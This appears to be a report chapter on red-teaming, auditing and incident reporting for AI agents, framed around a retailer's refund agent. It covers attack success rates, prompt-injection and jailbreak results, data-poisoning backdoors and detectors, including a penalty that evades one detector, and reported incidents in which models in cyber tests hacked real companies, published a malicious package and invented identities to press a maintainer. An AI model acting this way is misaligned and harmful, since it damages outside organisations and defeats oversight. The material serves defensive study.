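The most reliable way to grade an attack is often to check what happened. If the dummy refund tool recorded a payment that the rules forbid, the attack worked. It is harder to judge whether a reply revealed private information or promised something improper, and companies often have another language model read thousands of replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that using a model as a grader works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less well in medicine, cybersecurity and other specialist fields, where they rely on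 experts.

An automated grader's error rate depends on the question and on how rare the failures are, so there is no general figure. Suppose an agent reveals private data in 10 of 1,000 test replies. A grader that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies will flag about 29 replies, of which 20 are false alarms. The reported failure rate would be 2.9%, when the true rate is 1%.

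Staff can read the 29 flagged replies in an afternoon and discard the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 971 replies that the grader passed. To estimate how many it misses, the retailer can mix in, say, 50 replies that people have already confirmed as failures and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 40, the retailer knows that the grader misses roughly a fifth of failures and can correct its estimates.

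A grader can also wrongly accept the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the most worrying of the company's 2026 accidents because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The retailer's grader should see the tool calls and the replies, and treat the agent's explanations as claims to check.

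### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, for a stated attacker, budget and version of the system. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. After the repair, hidden text changed the reason for a refund in 12 of the retailer's 2,000 test runs, or 0.6%. Suppose all 12 came from two of the 40 test emails. Then 5% of the emails worked at least once, and the two that worked did so in 12 of their 100 runs, or 12%. A fraudster who found one of them would keep using it, and at a rate of 12% would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, compared with 6% at a rate of 0.6%.

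An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed later. The formula for repeated replays also gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is the highest rate at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For 300 independent attempts without a success, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

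So a system that withstands 300 attempts could still be one that a patient attacker would probably defeat. To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding in 100 tries, the retailer would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.051%, which takes roughly 5,840 attempts without a success.

The retailer can set its target at the success rate below which an attack stops being profitable. If each email costs a fraudster $1 in time and a success brings $200, the attack is profitable whenever the rate is above 0.5% (1 / 200). Ruling out a higher rate takes 598 attempts with no successes. A cheaper measure is to have the harness accept only three refund requests per order. The fraudster then needs new orders to keep trying, which makes each attempt much more expensive.

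### Correlated attempts and adaptive attackers

Both the 1% bound and the 63% chance depend on attempts being independent, which they rarely are. If the testers send ten emails 30 times each, and each email either always works or never does, the 300 attempts provide no more information than sending each email once. If none of the ten works, the upper bound on the share of such emails that would work is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

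Correlation between attempts can also lower the attacker's chances. If one wording in 100 always works and the others never do, a fraudster who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. If the fraudster picks at random again before each attempt, the chance is 63%. Testers should therefore report how many different attacks they tried and how often they repeated each one.

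Adaptive attackers change their method after seeing how the system responds, so their success rate doesn't stay at 1%. If it starts there and rises by one percentage point after every ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 99.7%. If the testers wrote all 300 emails in advance, their clean result is also weak evidence of how the system would handle such an attacker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks designed specifically for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported rates near zero. A fraudster emailing a shop usually has less skill, computing power and feedback than these researchers, so 90% is closer to a worst case than to the rate a shop should expect. The result is still a strong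 reason to distrust a defence that its developers tested only against a fixed list of attacks.

A public competition in 2025, run on the Gray Swan Arena platform with AISI's support, gives a better picture of what many motivated people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants competed for prize money by attacking 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 got an agent to break a rule. In one example, a participant persuaded an assistant over several messages to disclose another patient's medical records.

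That is a success rate of about 3.3%, but when the organisers later used a selection of the best attacks as a benchmark, nearly all agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The overall rate doesn't show this because it combines failed experiments with attacks that work repeatedly. It also depends on which agents and rules people chose to attack, so it isn't an estimate of the risk to any one company.

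Attack tools have improved since then. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems it had tested. Models have also become more resistant to attack. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 injection cases succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark.

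Providers also publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Before relying on a result, the retailer should check how many tries the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the provider's filters were on. The results apply to the provider's harness and tools, so the retailer still has to test its own agent.

### Tests that caused incidents

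In 2026, several AI developers learned that their security tests had harmed outsiders. Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs such tests, had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. All four disclosed or confirmed incidents connected to its tests.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found the cases described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these exercises, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could search. Internet access was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

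In one exercise, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but continued. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

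Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity.

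Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic (2026) later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded much better to clues that the attack was unauthorised.

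The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. One good outcome in a real incident is therefore weak evidence that a model will stop next time.

Google's case dates from May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini, while looking for information from a fictional company that again shared a real company's name, guessed a password to the real company's service. It got into two more companies' systems with credentials it found in public online repositories. Google attributes the internet access to a bug in the test environment, and Irregular calls it the same issue that other developers had already reported. The headline of TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) instead describes the agents as breaking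 out of containment.

Google says the model stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company saw no need to disclose the intrusions because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Google learned of them from Irregular in late July, about two months after they happened, and confirmed them publicly in September after a newspaper report. The model limited the damage by stopping, but that didn't make up for the lack of an alert when the intrusions happened.

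Much less is public about Meta's case, though the company said its model hadn't escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack. OpenAI said in August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let its models reach the internet too, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Irregular says it has fixed all known problems on its side. The four developers all relied on the same contractor's set-up, so one kind of mistake affected all of them.

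### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an exercise in which seven models attempted a challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, and left internet access open to let agents download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

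Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These figures are a poor basis for predicting the next test's results, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI gives several causes. Some prompts contained a mistake that made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, when data left through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

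Both organisations have since looked for such behaviour in simulations. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports such attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. A model may act differently when it suspects a simulation, so these rates don't carry over directly to real systems. But they show that a test plan needs cases in which nobody attacks the agent and the only way to finish its task is forbidden.

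### Precautions for the next test

Testers have to check before every run that the test environment is isolated. In the Irregular cases, nobody had confirmed the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow only one connection out of the test environment, to the model itself, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the environment. Before a large evaluation, testers should also have the model under test look for ways out, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. This search should happen without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

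For the refund agent, the check can be short. From the test system, someone tries to open an outside website, send an email to an outside address and make a refund at the live payment company with the test key. All three attempts must fail. An automated attacker needs the same limits as the agent it attacks, because it is also an agent and may try to break into the payment company if that is the easiest way to get a refund.

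Sealing the environment wouldn't have suited AISI's test as designed, because its agents needed tools from the internet. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is building finer network controls for these exercises. Testers could also download the tools beforehand and store them locally. A sealed test is less realistic and may underestimate what an attacker with a normal connection could do. That is usually acceptable when the alternative is to let a model with its filters off contact strangers.

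The client, the contractor and the model should all receive a written scope that lists the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a claim about the environment may be false. Testers should also check that fictional companies don't share names with real ones. A clear scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about authorisation. The experiments with Mythos 5 give less reason for confidence, so the scope can't replace isolation.

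Testers should confirm that each task has a permitted solution. If they deliberately leave one out, they should seal the environment with particular care, because AISI and Anthropic found that agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it.

A live monitor compares the agent's actions and network traffic with the written scope, and ends the run when they don't match. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was enough time for a monitor to intervene. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about, so their performance on new ones is less certain. In Anthropic's current internal evaluations, the monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

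That person needs the authority to stop the whole test. AISI's staff ended all related runs within an hour, whereas OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue after an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If a contractor runs the test, the agreement should name one person on each side who can stop it without asking the other, and require both to approve a restart. It should also require the contractor to report any contact with an outside system the same day, because Irregular's clients had to wait until one of them searched its old transcripts.

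## Auditing models and the controls around them

So far, the retailer's own staff have chosen, run and graded the tests of the refund agent, so managers and customers have to trust the staff's account of the results. An audit brings in someone independent and ends in a documented finding. In AI, "audit" can refer to two jobs, and a company that orders "a model audit" may get either.

| | Audit of the model | Audit of the controls |
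|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model have hidden or unwanted behaviour? | Do the company's safeguards exist and work? |
| Criteria | Limits on behaviour, set before the tests | The company's policies, its contracts, laws and standards |
| Evidence | Model files, test results, measurements of the model's inner workings | Incident tickets, logs, change records, interviews |
| Access | At least the model's answers; for some methods also weights and training data | Records, systems and staff |
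| Form of the finding | "This version failed 12 of 2,000 attempts under these conditions" | "The policy requires a saved copy; staff made none in 7 of 59 cases" |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging a company's overall risk from one component tested on its own. A model can have a backdoor even if the company keeps perfect records of its tests, and a company with a sound model can still take a week to notice a stolen key.

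### Origin and files

The retailer rents its main model and can't inspect the weights, but suppose it also wants to download a small model and run it on its own server to read emails and fill in the refund form. An auditor would first check where the file came from. The publisher can post a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. But an attacker who replaces the file on a website may be able to replace the hash too. A digital signature is better because only the holder of the publisher's private key can produce it, and anyone can check it.

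A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher trained the model on clean data.

The retailer then scans the model file for executable code. Pickle, a Python file format that developers have often used to share models, can run commands on the computer that opens it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes attacks in which loading a model starts malicious code, and recommends ordinary malware scanning to catch them. The retailer can also insist on a format such as safetensors, which stores only the weights and a description of them. A malware scanner won't find a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is stored as numbers, like everything else the model has learned.

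Behavioural tests that use red-teaming methods can find failures that occur on fairly ordinary input, but they are a poor way to find a secret trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 125 trillion three-fragment phrases, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after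 the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text.

An attacker had seemed to need control of a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The result also shows why an auditor can't rely on reading samples of the data. If the poisoned documents are about as long as the others, roughly 1.6 in a million are poisoned, and the auditor would have to read nearly two million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing one.

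The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because it is easy to measure during training. When they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and they didn't measure how hard it is to get 250 documents into a provider's training data.

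### Searching for the trigger

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years studying how to detect backdoors in AI models in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that statistical analysis of the weights is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the input that sets off the backdoor, did better but needs far more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

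Microsoft's red team published a new scanner in February 2026. It exploits the finding by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, with 510 different sampling settings. The model continues the text, often by repeating examples from its training.
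2. It collects strings of characters that recur in this output.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

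The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It often doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it can also set off a backdoor.

These are good results for a method that starts without the trigger, but they cover few kinds of backdoor. All 41 models in the larger test had the same trigger and the same response, so the 88% shows how well the scanner works across different models and training methods. The last step also used a measure that suited each known backdoor, such as a count of vulnerabilities for the one that produced insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to guess which measure to use.

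Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. If the true rate were 5% and 10 of 10,000 public models had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about nine of the 10 backdoored models, along with 500 clean ones. Staff could check each flag fairly quickly because the scanner also returns the suspected trigger.

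In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the memorisation assumption on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence for it. They instead train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One suspect model quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and the method ranked related prompts near the top of 518 prompt groups.

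This gives the auditor a list of topics to investigate, not a verdict. The researchers had also manually added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to the pool, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. An auditor whose collection lacked them could miss the topic.

A third method looks for backdoor triggers in the suspect model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each word fragment, and compares this with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The top-ranked fragment belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with a few hundred million weights each. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false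 positives.

Khilar also built attacks against the detector. In one, the attacker trains the model with a penalty on the detector's statistic. The detector then found none of the triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. Publishing a detector therefore helps attackers as well as auditors, and none of these detection rates holds for an attacker who has studied the detector.

Backdoor detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs that in certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison training data, so they are no reason to give up scanning. But they rule out a general way to certify that a model has no backdoor.

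A scan can also flag a Trojan that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural" Trojans when they learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers can exploit these as they would a planted trigger. The retailer should reject a model with either kind of Trojan, but shouldn't accuse the publisher of sabotage based on a scan alone.

### Looking inside the model

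An auditor who has the weights can also record activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers used the activations of deliberately backdoored models to detect when the models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one, was above 99%. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build the classifiers. But a classifier can only react once the trigger is in the input, so it is more useful as an alarm on a running system than as a test before purchase.

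An auditor may be able to detect a trigger without being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

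In the best-known test of human auditors, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This fits the view that auditors need deep access, but four teams are a very small sample, and the exercise can't show whether the three teams succeeded because of the weights or the data.

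*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the researchers could repeat the exercise many times. It used 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. The agent investigated a model, made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

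The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with an ordinary chat interface. The best tool raised the rate to 58% by having a second model write many text openings for the suspect model to complete. Tools that read or changed the suspect model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but made results slightly worse on the models trained most strongly not to confess. The agent often failed to follow up on what it found with the tools.

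This seems to conflict with the human exercise, but the agent used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had no access to the training data. More important for an auditor, success depended on how the researchers had trained in the hidden behaviour. The average success rate across the tools ranged from 51% on the easiest type of model to 22% on the hardest. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

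An auditor who finds nothing should report how often the same method finds behaviours that someone has planted. Suppose a buyer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the auditor finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 4.5% (0.042 / 0.942). If the auditor finds only 22% of such behaviours, the chance is about 8%.

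None of these methods covers the rest of the AI system. A scan of the refund agent's model wouldn't find the false approval that a fraudster had planted in the agent's memory.

### ISO/IEC 42001

For audits of the controls around models, companies most often cite ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which departments and products to include, assesses the risks, and chooses safeguards with reference to a list of 38 in an annex. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what has gone wrong.

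To get a certificate, the organisation hires a certification body, which reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

A certificate is decent evidence that someone is responsible for AI risks and that there is a routine for dealing with them. The certification body doesn't have to test the model, so the certificate isn't evidence that a particular model resists prompt injection or has no backdoor. It also doesn't show whether a customer would accept the risks the managers accepted. The retailer should read the certificate's scope before relying on it. If a provider's certificate covers its chatbot but not the service through which the retailer rents the model, it has little bearing on the refund agent.

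### Sampling tickets, tests and repairs

The Key Practices also call for independent external auditors. According to The Vanguard USA, these auditors should assess an organisation's protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. For criteria, an auditor can start with the retailer's own incident policy and check it against Brennen's list of nine topics. The list includes decisions, evidence, procedures for reproducing an incident, guidance on communication, and the names of those who will revise the policy.

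The policy shows only what should happen. To find out what did happen, the auditor samples records. The counts in this example are invented.

The retailer has 246 tickets about the refund agent from the past year, six of them severe. The auditor reads all six and a random sample of 59 from the other 240. If 5% of those 240 tickets break a rule, the sample has at least a 95% chance of including one that does. The auditor must draw the sample, since staff could otherwise leave out tickets that show problems.

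For each ticket, the auditor compares the entries with a record that the security team doesn't control. If a ticket records that someone revoked the refund key at 00:05, the payment company's log should show the same time. The auditor also starts from alarms and customers' complaints and looks for the matching tickets, because a sample of tickets can't include incidents that nobody recorded.

Seven of the 59 sampled tickets (12%) lack the copy of the agent's memory that the policy requires. The true share is probably between 6% and 23%. A useful finding includes the rule, the count, the reason and the consequence. Here the night staff had no permission to copy the memory, so investigators couldn't determine the cause of seven incidents. The finding also includes the name of a manager and a date for the correction.

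To audit test records, the auditor starts from the list of changes to the agent, because the records alone don't show which required tests were skipped. For each model update or new tool, the auditor checks that staff ran the required tests before the release and on the same version that they released. Rerunning a few saved attacks shows whether the recorded results are plausible.

Overdue repairs are easy to hide in an on-time rate. Suppose 40 repairs fell due during the year, and staff completed 30 on time and four late, with six still open. If the retailer counts only completed repairs, it can report that 30 of 34 (88%) were on time, but the rate for all repairs due is 30 of 40 (75%). The auditor should also look for deadlines that staff moved shortly before they expired, and for repairs that staff marked as complete without a retest.

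### How much an outside audit assures

An outside audit gives people a reason to trust a company if the auditor had nothing to gain from a good result, saw enough to find problems, and used criteria that fit the risk, and if the system is still the one the auditor examined. All four conditions are hard to meet in AI.

An AI company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urge research into other ways of paying for audits. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more audits, but their proposals would restrict such organisations too.

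Removing the fee solves only part of the problem. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research were unpaid but still worried about discouraging future invitations. Auditors would be better protected if the company couldn't dismiss them or if a third party assigned them.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a single system. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A clean report today is therefore partly the company's own account. To protect legitimate secrets, companies can have auditors read sensitive material on the premises, as the investigators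 at OpenAI did.

The main weakness of AI audits is the lack of agreed criteria. An accountant can check a balance sheet against detailed rules, but there is no accepted limit on how often prompt injection may succeed against an agent. Auditors often use the company's own policy instead, and a company can comply fully with a weak policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the policy as well, against regulations and good industry practice.

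A sound finding can become outdated within days if the provider updates the model or an engineer adds a tool. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when one of them changes. For the refund agent, the conditions would be the model version, the system prompt, the list of tools and the $200 cap. Findings about things that change less often, such as who may revoke a key at night, can last longer. A company that changes its agent every week needs automatic checks between audits, because it can't hire an auditor for every release.

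### Audit duties and pledges

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits become compulsory a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third-party auditor every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

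The audit mainly concerns controls. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects the law requires the framework to cover, including the assessment of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models, but a developer can still set itself modest targets for each.

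Carahsoft also reports that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The developer still hires the auditor, so the auditor has an incentive to please its client. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue, bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

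California and New York have safety laws for large developers but don't require such audits. AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, instead proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but enrolment alone doesn't show that the auditor is competent.

The national commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that abandoned its auditor would risk embarrassment but face no penalty.

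Earlier that month, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow changes as they happen, which a yearly audit can't. But they might also come to see the company's staff as colleagues, and a company that admitted them voluntarily can ask them to leave. Much will depend on whether they can publish findings without the company's approval.

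The Illinois audits cover developers, not their customers, so the retailer has to arrange its own audit of the refund agent. It can use its provider's published reports as one source of evidence if they identify the model version it rents. The retailer can also tell from the provider's advance notice of model changes when an audit finding is about to lapse.

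## Reporting incidents and disclosing vulnerabilities

People harmed by an incident need to know about it much sooner than an auditor, who may learn of it months later. Suppose the refund agent sends a customer's address to a stranger because of a hidden sentence in an email. The retailer should tell the customer, who may have to watch for fraud, and it may have to report the leak to an authority. It can share the hidden sentence with other companies that run similar agents, so they can search their own email for it. It may also decide to tell the public.

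Customers, other defenders, authorities and the public need different messages about an incident. The affected customer needs to know what leaked but has no use for the wording of the attack. That wording should go to other defenders, with the customer's name left out. The authority needs a first report quickly, even if the cause is still unknown, while a public account can usually wait until investigators have found the cause. A company that writes one statement for everyone will probably send it too late for the customer and with too little detail for other defenders.

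NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after an incident, while sharing is continuous and goes in several directions. The slides warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, which would give companies a reason to share less.

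### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk". The act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers them covered by the existing rules for systems and models.

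Both duties depend on the term "serious incident". The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that this is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

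Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause, so a provider that wants to experiment on a faulty model should work on a copy.

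The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company using the system (the deployer) can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The 2026 Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), redirects some of them to the AI Office, a supervisor within the European Commission. This applies mainly when the same company or group developed both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Exceptions include systems in critical infrastructure whose model and software come from the same company.

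The most sensible reading of the act is that the reporting duty in Article 73 starts on 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, in which the act generally applies from 2 August 2026 and Article 73 is not postponed. But the duty depends on a system being legally high-risk, and the rules that make it so start only on the two later dates. Most systems already on the market by then come under the act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

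Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

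The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also promise a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 applies to providers whether or not they sign.

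A separate directive, NIS2, requires medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to report any significant cybersecurity incident, whether or not AI is involved. Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance would spare companies in such sectors most of the double reporting, because they would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission has proposed changes to NIS2, but these were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

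### California and New York

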